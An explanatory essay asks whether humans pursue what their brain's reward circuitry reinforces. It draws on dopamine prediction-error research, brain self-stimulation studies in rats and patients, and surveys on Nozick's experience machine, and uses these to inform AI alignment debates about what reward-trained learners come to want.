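# Whether humans are aligned with their own reward circuitry

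## What the question asks, and the brain systems it concerns

The human brain's reward circuitry is a set of largely innate circuits that respond to food, injury, warmth, company and much else, and these responses change what a person learns to do and to want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, are interested in this circuitry because engineers also train AI systems by reward, and they want to know what a learner trained this way comes to want. Humans are an available test case because they grow up under a reward system and become very capable. The question is whether they end up pursuing what that system rewards or something else.

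Suppose an office worker has resolved to eat fewer sweets, and someone leaves a box of doughnuts in the kitchen. The worker finds the first doughnut delicious but gets little pleasure from the second. An hour later, despite the resolution and the faded pleasure, the sight of the box is as tempting as it was before. Meanwhile, sugar and fat are reaching the gut, and signals about their nutritional content travel to the brain and strengthen the habit of walking to the kitchen when a box appears.

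Experiments have found that people can want such food more than their liking for it explains. *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018) describes an auction in which people bid for foods while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They bid more for foods that combine fat and carbohydrate, as a doughnut does, than for equally familiar and equally liked foods with the same calories but only one of the two. The extra value was associated with activity in the dorsal striatum and other areas involved in valuing rewards. A follow-up, *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the effect again after accounting for liking and portion size, but only in participants of healthy weight. According to that paper, the effect may matter little in real food choices, where liking and other factors also vary.

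### Innate circuits and learning circuits

In *Two Subsystems*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain's regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. He estimates that more than 90% of the brain's volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It holds the reflexes and drives that the genome specifies, and it sends the learning regions the signals that train them.

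The division explains how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's cortex and a human's both learn, but squirrels are rewarded for burying nuts, and humans for winning the regard of other humans, among other things. Byrnes admits that this oversimplifies. A clearer example is AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. Its reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each situation produces, was just plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, so all its strategy came from learning.

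The human list of innate drives and aversions is much longer. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment among the innate aversions, and compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives. The circuitry's innate triggers, also called primary rewards in the literature, are the things it responds to without learning, such as sweetness or injury. How much reward a trigger produces depends on the state of the body. An underfed animal gets more reward for finding food, and puberty or a change in social rank shifts the balance between drives.

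Chen and Macosko's evidence comes from recent atlases that catalogue the cell types of the whole mouse brain. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum hold enormous numbers of neurons but consist largely of the same types repeated. The hypothalamus and brainstem hold far fewer neurons but far more types, many of them found in only one small nucleus. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution enlarged the learning regions by copying a few modules and extended the innate ones by adding a specialized part for each job. They credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing, so their review does not independently support his interpretation, though the cell counts hold whether or not he is right. The counts also do not show that those cells supply reward. Stimulation experiments come closer to showing this, because switching on particular groups of cells in rodents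 produces thirst, itch, nausea or the apparent experience of social isolation.

This division somewhat resembles the "triune brain", a popular model from the 1960s and 70s that stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that model, as do Chen and Macosko. The earliest vertebrates already had an ancestral version of the cortex alongside a hypothalamus, and even fruit flies have a learning center. If compassion belongs to the innate part, then that part also produces more than base urges.

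The innate circuits have no direct access to the concepts a person learns. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse, which needs to flee from a dark shape expanding overhead, such as a hawk, before it has learned anything. The genome cannot attach the flight circuit to neurons in the visual cortex, because what the mouse sees determines which of those neurons come to represent dark shapes. So the innate system has its own crude visual processor, the superior colliculus. No comparable built-in detector exists for debt, exam grades or soy sauce. A person can badly want to get out of debt, but that goal has to come from innate rewards combined with learned ideas.

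How the two get connected is less settled. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, even though nothing in the brainstem represents "colleague". Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning regions learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do, which ties learned ideas to innate reactions. The essay presents the proposal as promising but far from validated in its details.

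Many scientists reject the premise that the cortex starts out blank and think it has useful content from the start. In *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists among them most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and a school of cognitive science around Joshua Tenenbaum. If they are right, some human goals may owe less to reward than Byrnes supposes. He claims that every human desire, even the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. He points out that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. That is a fair argument that motivation of this kind needs some reward to get going. But a desire can come from reward without being a desire *for* reward, and most of the disagreement about human alignment is about this distinction.

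### How a reward changes what an animal expects

The standard mathematical account of learning from reward is temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. Its central quantity is the value of a situation, V(s), meaning the total reward the learner can expect from that situation onward, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

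Each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size, and a reward two steps away counts for 81%.

An animal could in principle learn these values by waiting to see how everything turned out, but it would then have to remember which of its earlier predictions to correct. Temporal-difference learning gets around the difficulty by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it. When the animal moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, the error in its prediction is

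δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward prediction error, δ, is the reward received plus what the animal now expects, minus what it had expected. The animal then adds a fraction α of this error to the old value, so that V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

For example, a mouse hears a tone and then gets a piece of cheese worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The tone comes rarely and without warning, so the value of the silence before it stays near zero. On the first trial, the mouse doesn't expect the cheese, which produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and raises the tone's value from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, because the mouse passes from a situation worth nothing to one worth 0.5. The cheese is now partly expected, so its error falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

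| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | Error at the tone | Error at the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Then, with no cheese | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The cheese is worth 1 throughout the training, but the error moves from the cheese to the tone. If the experimenter then withholds the cheese, the error at the time the cheese was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the tone begins to lose its value.

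### Dopamine as the error signal

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched this pattern to recordings from single neurons in monkeys. The neurons lie in the midbrain and release dopamine in areas including the striatum and the frontal cortex. At first they fired a short burst when a monkey received unexpected fruit juice. Over several days, the monkey then learned to touch a lever when a light came on. By the end of training, the neurons fired the burst at the light and did not respond to the juice. When the juice did not arrive, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded alike to juice and to a piece of apple, as expected of a signal that carries a single number.

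Later experiments used an effect called blocking to test whether the signal causes learning or merely accompanies it. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and the experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A Brief History of Dopamine Prediction Errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers supplied the missing surprise artificially by stimulating the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats then learned about the sound.

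Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A Hardwired Neural Circuit for Temporal Difference Learning*, looked for the subtraction itself. They let mice smell an odor and then, instead of giving a natural reward, stimulated dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Over training, the odor excited one class of striatal neuron increasingly strongly, much as V rises in the table. The dopamine neurons began to respond to the odor, and their activity dipped when the stimulation was left out. Both changes were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. The team also activated the striatal neurons directly, and dopamine rose when their activity began and fell when it stopped. The pathway between the striatal neurons and the dopamine neurons therefore appears to compute a difference over time. From the pathway's behavior, the team estimated a discount factor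 of roughly 0.53 per second, though another laboratory had estimated about 0.9.

The account has other problems. There are several kinds of dopamine neurons, and many do not signal reward prediction errors. Some respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth. Dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think no adjustment to the standard model can explain this finding, and they expect the field either to improve the model greatly or to abandon it. *Duration Between Rewards Controls the Rate of Behavioral and Dopaminergic Learning* reports that mice learn more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards are further apart, so the number of pairings in a fixed period makes no difference to how much they learn. A fixed α, as in the cheese example, would predict more learning from more pairings. *Recent Advances in Understanding the Role of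 Phasic Dopamine Activity* describes dopamine neurons responding to a cue that had never come before a reward, only before another cue that later did, so the predictions behind the error evidently draw on more than a tally of past rewards.

Some dopamine neurons carry a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever led up to it, and that signal depends on the expected outcome as well as the actual one. Most of what follows relies only on this modest core of the theory, which is among the best-replicated findings in neuroscience.

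### Dopamine, pleasure and reward

Dopamine and reward are different, though popular writing often treats them and pleasure as one thing. For the trained mouse in the table, the cheese still yields a full unit of reward but no longer produces any prediction error. On the standard account, the mouse's dopamine neurons therefore don't respond to the cheese, even though its innate circuits still respond to food.

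Pleasure is also separate, and does not appear in the equation. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge use "wanting" for the motivational pull of a thing or its cues, and "liking" for the pleasure of having it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they attribute wanting to dopamine and argue that liking does not depend on it, since rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum stop seeking food but still lick their lips at sugar. Liking seems to come from what *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls hedonic hotspots, small areas of tissue that lie outside the large dopamine system and are more easily disrupted than it is. That fragility may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

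The quotation marks distinguish this kind of wanting from considered desire. The office worker "wants" the doughnut but also wants, in the ordinary sense, to leave it alone. This kind of "wanting" is also compatible with the idea of dopamine as a teaching signal. In the model by Schultz and colleagues, dopamine already both adjusts predictions for the future and influences the current choice of action.

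In daily life, wanting and liking tend to occur together. *The Roles of Implicit Approach Motivation and Explicit Reward*, a survey of social media users, found a moderate correlation between them (0.38). People who reacted more strongly to the apps' logos reported more wanting and checked the apps more often, but they did not report noticeably more liking. Liking was still the better predictor of how long people spent on the apps. Wanting and liking can therefore differ, but for most people the difference is usually small and becomes large only under unusual conditions such as addiction.

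### Three senses of "aligned"

*What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* is a question posted in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. Quintin Pope replied that the brain is "not inner aligned, not even close". A learner is inner aligned if it adopts the objective that its training rewarded. Pope's main evidence was that people are reluctant to wirehead, that is, to obtain the reward signal or pleasure without the things that normally cause it. Another participant doubted that the claim meant anything, and asked what the brain would be aligned with, and whether cutting the nerves of pleasure and stimulating the brain directly would count as alignment or as a failure of it.

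The objection is a good one, and answering it requires specifying which relation is meant. A person might want the reward signal itself, however it is caused. A person might want the innate triggers that normally cause it, such as food, warmth and the company of friends, and not care about the signal. Or a person might live in a way that earns a lot of reward, whatever they want. Measuring this last relation requires adding up the reward, r, rather than the prediction error, because good dinners that a person fully expects provide plenty of reward but hardly any prediction error. It also requires assuming that a person has a single reward function, which is open to doubt.

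Three guests could get the same amount of reward from a dinner while wanting different things. Anna comes for the food and the company, which are innate triggers of the reward signal, and would be insulted by the offer of a pill that produced the same reward at home. Boris wants the signal itself. He comes because dinners reliably make him feel good, and he would take the pill instead. Clara wants neither the signal nor its triggers. She comes because she promised the host, although she isn't looking forward to it, and she would come even if she expected a dull evening. If the host were ill and the food bad, she would still keep her promise but get very little reward.

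Pope's case relies on people's refusal to wirehead. That refusal is evidence against the idea that people want the reward signal itself, but not against the idea that they want things that trigger it, such as food and friends. Two people who agree about every fact of human behavior can still give opposite answers about whether humans are aligned with their reward circuitry, if one takes "aligned" to mean wanting the signal and the other takes it to mean wanting the things that trigger it.

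Whether people are aligned with their reward circuitry is related to, but separate from, whether they pursue genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on their genes. Natural selection acts on fitness, but as the Asterisk essay points out, fitness comes too late in life to train anyone, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards such as food, warmth, play and social bonds. A couple who use contraception may be pursuing exactly what their reward circuitry reinforces while doing nothing for their fitness.

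The question also depends on whether a person's values are judged by what they do or by what they endorse on reflection. In the same LessWrong discussion, Byrnes described two brothers who are both addicted to cigarettes and both want to quit. One succeeds, while the other fails whenever he tries and smokes for the rest of his life. Their values about smoking are opposite if judged by their actions, but the same if judged by what they would say after thinking it over. Byrnes thinks most people use the word "values" in the second sense, and his questioner was inclined to agree after hearing the example.

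Each of the cases ahead, from brain electrodes to hunger strikes, raises three questions: what did the circuitry reinforce, what did the person pursue, and what did the person endorse on reflection? For the office worker with the doughnuts, the circuitry reinforced the trip to the kitchen, the worker pursued the doughnut, and on reflection the worker endorsed leaving it in the box.

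## Electrodes that stimulate the reward system directly

A doughnut activates the reward system through the tongue and gut, while an electrode in the right part of the brain activates it directly. Such electrodes are the closest thing to wireheading that researchers have tried on animals and people.

### Rats with a pedal

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University, while trying to replicate a Yale finding that a current in one brain area made rats avoid whatever they had just been doing. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to give quarter-second shocks to a rat in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then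 reported that rats would press a lever repeatedly when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the forebrain. NeuWrite West's commentary on the paper, *Olds & Milner, 1954*, describes the rate of pressing as about the same as for natural rewards.

Other sites were far more powerful. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a box with a pedal placed so that a rat stepped on it whenever it looked out of the only opening. With no current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour. When each press delivered an electrical pulse of up to half a second, the rate depended on the position of the electrode's tip.

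| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

In one early experiment with 76 electrodes spread over the midbrain and forebrain, only 36 made rats press the pedal for more stimulation. Another 11 made them avoid the pedal, and the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

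Olds also made rats run a maze for the pulse, to test whether they were seeking it or only pressing out of some local compulsion in a small box. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had felt any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, then 30, then 12. They were evidently heading for something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next few pulses. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated for food.

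Whether the rats became sated also depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

### When rats starved

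The best-known story from this research is that rats pressed a lever for stimulation so persistently that they seemed to starve themselves. *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) describes one such experiment, in which rats that were short of food could press for either food or stimulation. The strength of the current mattered, though. In a similar test with water as the alternative, rats that received a weaker current pressed mostly for water.

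In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) point out that the starvation studies used a complicated design with periods of food deprivation. Later experimenters got similar results when they replaced the brain stimulation with other new stresses. Furlanetti and colleagues therefore gave 12 rats constant access to food and continuously stimulated their medial forebrain bundle, a tract that carries dopamine fibers forward from the midbrain, for three to six weeks. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6% of their weight, then regained it while the stimulation continued.

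That result is reassuring about the safety of the current, but these rats received it whatever they did, so it strengthened no particular action and took no time away from eating. Starvation is a risk when an animal has to work for strong stimulation and has only limited chances to eat.

Stein and Ray (1959) let rats adjust the strength of their own stimulation with two levers. Both levers delivered the same pulse, but one made the next pulse slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. Two rats, followed for four and six hours, switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range rather than only raising it. They may still have been getting as much reward as they could, because a stronger current reaches more tissue, which can include punishing areas. Olds found that in the middle of the hypothalamus, where rewarding and punishing areas intermingle, raising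 the current sometimes made rats press less.

The circuitry clearly reinforced pressing, and the rats sought the stimulation despite some harm to themselves. It is less clear whether they wanted the reward signal itself. Olds thought the current excited cells that normally respond to food or sex. If so, the pulse may have been much like a meal that never filled the rat up, and an animal that cared only about food might press just as hard. People in such studies can at least give their own accounts of why they pressed.

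### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, hoping to treat schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He later gave a handful of them buttons they could press to stimulate themselves.

The most famous subject was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and depression. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, state openly that the study aimed to change his sexual orientation. As part of the procedure, they stimulated his brain while he had sex with a prostitute whom Heath had hired. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, which makes it doubtful that he consented freely. Critics now condemn the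 study as conversion therapy. A behavior therapy task force has attached a notice to a comparable study, Sandford, Tustin and Priest (1975), *Increasing heterosexual arousal in two adult male homosexuals*, calling such practices discredited and associated with harm. Heath maintained that B-19 remained heterosexual, but according to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy*, he had both homosexual and heterosexual relations in the following 11 months.

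Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes the press counts from Heath's own reports. In three sessions, B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested whenever the staff took the button away. The 1,500 presses took three hours, or about one every seven seconds. That is obsessive by ordinary standards, but only a tenth of the rate of Olds's rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus.

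Heath wrote that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and of reading what he wanted into his data. This criticism casts more doubt on the reported feelings than on the press counts, because a machine can count presses but Heath had to interpret the feelings.

Heath had earlier doubted that pressing meant pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his 1963 paper on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, a book by the brain-implant pioneer José Delgado, describes a patient who may have had such a reason. The man had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly, and he carried a stimulator that counted his presses over 17 weeks. The button he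 used most stimulated a point in the septal region and made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often became impatient and anxious. The same button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a good medical reason to keep pressing it.

### A patient who could not stop

The most damaging human case began as a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in a nucleus of the right thalamus that relays sensation from the body. She had a device that let her start and adjust the stimulation. She discovered that it produced erotic sensations and began to stimulate herself compulsively.

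The science writer Lone Frank describes the woman's case further in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* The woman turned the current up almost to full power and sometimes spent whole days stimulating herself. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children and neglected her hygiene. The stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She sought help only after her family pressured her. Portenoy and colleagues also recorded weakness and loss of feeling on her left side while the current was on. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, or treatment with implanted electrodes.

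Her electrode placement and her condition were both unusual. The electrode was in the thalamic relay, which lies outside the places where Olds found the highest press rates, and her doctors had chosen that site to relieve pain. Hers is also a single case, published because it was extraordinary. Still, it shows that a person with a family and no apparent earlier interest in wireheading can come to neglect nearly everything else to keep pressing a button.

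### Wanting without much liking

Berridge thinks many of the famous electrodes produced a strong desire for more stimulation but little pleasure. He and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach argue this in *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* (Scientific American, 2012). Part of their evidence comes from rats with electrodes that raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Switching on the current makes these rats eat more sweets, but they wipe their mouths and shake their heads while eating, as rats do when they taste something bitter. The current makes them want the sweets more and, if anything, like them less.

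Berridge and Kringelbach searched the literature and found no evidence that any patient with the classic electrodes had explicitly called the stimulation pleasurable. B-19 never exclaimed that it felt nice, and he and others often reported an urge for sex or, in one patient, for a drink. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* cites a result that fits this account. In 1964 Heath reported that septal stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees, but it never produced an orgasm.

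But Heath did report that B-19 felt pleasure, and Kringelbach and Berridge quote the report before discounting it. They are right that a doctor's summary, particularly Heath's, is weaker evidence than a patient's own words, but other doctors have also reported pleasant effects. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews the use of septal stimulation against severe pain. In a group of 19 patients, low currents relieved pain for some, and higher ones brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Other patients felt flushing, tingling or nausea. Kringelbach and Berridge also had a patient, an amputee with pain in his missing limb, who felt deep pleasure when they stimulated an area in his brainstem.

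Some electrodes produce pleasure, but a high press rate is not enough to identify them. Berridge's interpretation is well supported for rats with electrodes in the accumbens and plausible for B-19, though the surviving evidence is too poor to settle what B-19 felt.

Whether B-19 enjoyed the stimulation matters for the three senses of "aligned". If he pressed 1,500 times because each press felt wonderful, he was pursuing pleasure much as Boris does at the dinner party. If he pressed without enjoying it much, the current had made him want something he might not have considered worth having.

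### Patients who ask for more or less current

Modern patients give better testimony because doctors now ask how they feel at each setting. Frank describes a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he came in for a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried a range of voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

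They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both. The next day he felt fine but asked Synofzik to turn it up before he went home, so he could be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused. The man accepted this, but he later stopped coming for checkups, and Synofzik did not know what had become of him.

He wanted more stimulation than he had but less than the maximum, which resembles the behavior of Stein and Ray's rats. His preferences are also hard to explain as wanting alone, because he rated the feeling itself highly. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) also reports smiling and euphoria in a patient with electrodes near the accumbens.

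Other patients want less stimulation. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus to control the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. After a change of settings he became agitated and impulsive, and at a restaurant he grabbed a waitress. He described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". He went to a local neurologist, and the symptoms stopped after the neurologist changed the settings. When his doctors later switched on the responsible contact under controlled conditions, he immediately became ecstatic. His score on a questionnaire where lower scores mean better mood fell from 43 to −4. Between 4% and 15% of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in this area have episodes of elevated mood.

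The current changed what this man pursued, but he did not endorse it. The German patient did endorse a higher setting, at least the day after he tried one.

The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients demanding more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle in depressed patients, told Frank that he had never seen hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, in any of them. He said that when the current is too high, the worst they get is a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Neither observation addresses whether patients demand more current. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) reports that rats will run uphill over hurdles to stimulate this same tract. But doctors set the current for Schläpfer's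 patients, while the rats had to run for theirs and B-19 and Portenoy's patient each had a button, which gave the reward signal an action to strengthen.

### Neuroscientists who decline the implant

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued from the availability of such implants that people do not maximize inner reward. In an online discussion, another participant had suggested that humans had abandoned evolution's goal in favor of various rewards inside the brain. Turner replied that if people worked that way, they would be wireheaders. He said that neuroscientists know how to wirehead a human, and that some could probably arrange it for themselves but don't.

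An obvious objection is that even someone who wants more reward has good reasons to refuse the operation. It means brain surgery on a healthy person. Frank puts the cost at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care, and the battery needs replacing every three to five years. The operation also carries considerable stigma. When Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published their first results on severe depression in 2005, bloggers denounced them for bringing back the lobotomy. A neuroscientist would also have to find a willing surgeon, and Synofzik would not even turn up the voltage on an implant already in place.

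The benefit is also uncertain. Fewer than half the electrodes in Olds's early experiment were rewarding, and if Berridge is right, even a rewarding one might cause craving without much pleasure. A scientist who knows this research has good reason to decline an implant, whatever they ultimately want.

This objection considerably weakens Turner's argument but doesn't refute it. Someone who cared only about the reward signal would consider $100,000 a modest price for decades of it, and would mind neglecting their family only if that reduced the signal. Such people would probably be pressing for safer implants, and there is little sign that neuroscientists are. Knowing neuroscientists' reasons for not getting implants would settle the matter. A scientist who fears infection might still want the signal, but one who fears ceasing to care about their children wants something else. Surveys about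 imagined machines come closer to separating these motives because the machines carry no surgical risk.

Like Pope's version, Turner's argument counts only against wanting the signal itself, and it relies on people who have never had the stimulation. Those who have had it often behave differently: B-19 protested when the sessions ended, Portenoy's patient gave up two years of family life, and the German patient asked for a higher setting within a day of trying one. The man with Parkinson's disease, however, wanted his euphoria to stop. All of these people were also ill before they received an electrode, and relief from depression or pain is worth more to them than to a healthy neuroscientist. But illness alone does not explain why Portenoy's patient, who accepted the implant for her pain, neglected her children for it. A likelier explanation is that pressing the button thousands of times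 strengthened her desire to press it. A reward signal can strengthen only what someone has actually done or thought, so it could not have had this effect on neuroscientists who have never pressed the button.

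## Refusing the experience machine

For half a century philosophers have discussed an imaginary device that offers pleasure without the surgery, cost or stigma of a brain implant.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The machine could give them any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and while inside they would believe it was really happening. They would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after others. In a second version from 1989, friendly aliens provide the machines and the choice is for life.

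Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither courageous nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made. He later added that few parents would wish their child a happy life in which friends only pretended to admire them and their spouse had secret affairs, even if the child never found out.

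Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. For decades most philosophers treated his argument as close to conclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the argument moves from what most people value to what is valuable, which does not follow directly. That gap matters less here, because alignment with the reward circuitry depends on what people want, not on what they ought to want. Someone who wanted only the reward signal, or the pleasure that comes with it, should agree to plug into the machine.

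The machine also tests something an electrode cannot, because it imitates the usual causes of pleasure instead of bypassing them. In the machine, the dinner guest Anna would taste the same food and hear the same laughter, and her innate circuits would respond just as they do at a real table. If she still insists on her actual friends, she wants something that no innate circuit can detect. Her attachment is a learned value, and its object is the friends themselves, not the sights and sounds that made her fond of them.

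### How many people refuse, and why

Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71% refused a shorter version in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven. Professional philosophers answer similarly. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from 2020, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter, or leaned that way, and 13% said they would. The organizers wonder in PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* whether they should have asked if entering is rational, which is a different question because people can think a choice rational and still not make it.

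The people who refuse may value something besides their own experience, as Nozick thought. Or they may prefer the life they already have, doubt that the machine would work as promised, or find it frightening.

Weijers asked his students to justify their answers, and many distrusted the offer. Of those who refused, 34% ignored part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. About 10% seemed to exaggerate it, calling the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that unnaturalness is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason that even someone who cared only about pleasure could give.

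Distrust and fear do not account for most refusals, however. Excluding every refusal that ignored or exaggerated the scenario leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining students chose reality. This calculation takes the students' reasons at face value, and people are often poor judges of why they chose something. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found similar failures to imagine the scenario as described among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher, for example, gave the reason "I cannot ignore my husband and son".

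Some of the fear may be a reaction to novelty. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* presents four studies of how people judge technology, with a total of 2,454 participants. In one, people rated an unfamiliar technology more favorably when they heard that it dated from before their birth. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces very pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. This may be because a pill is more familiar than a tank, or because it leaves people in contact with the world. Someone who takes it still has breakfast with their real family but enjoys it far more. Whatever caused the rise, about half the participants were willing to take pleasure without its usual causes, which is a form of wireheading. That complicates Pope's argument from people's reluctance to wirehead.

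### Preferring the life one already has

People tend to keep what they have even when they never chose it. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped when given the chance. Psychologists call this tendency status quo bias, and it could explain why people refuse the machine even if they do not care about reality.

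Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by telling students that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine and asking whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about the life outside, 13% when that life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they know, real or virtual, so their reluctance to plug in is no evidence that they value reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, makes a similar case and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

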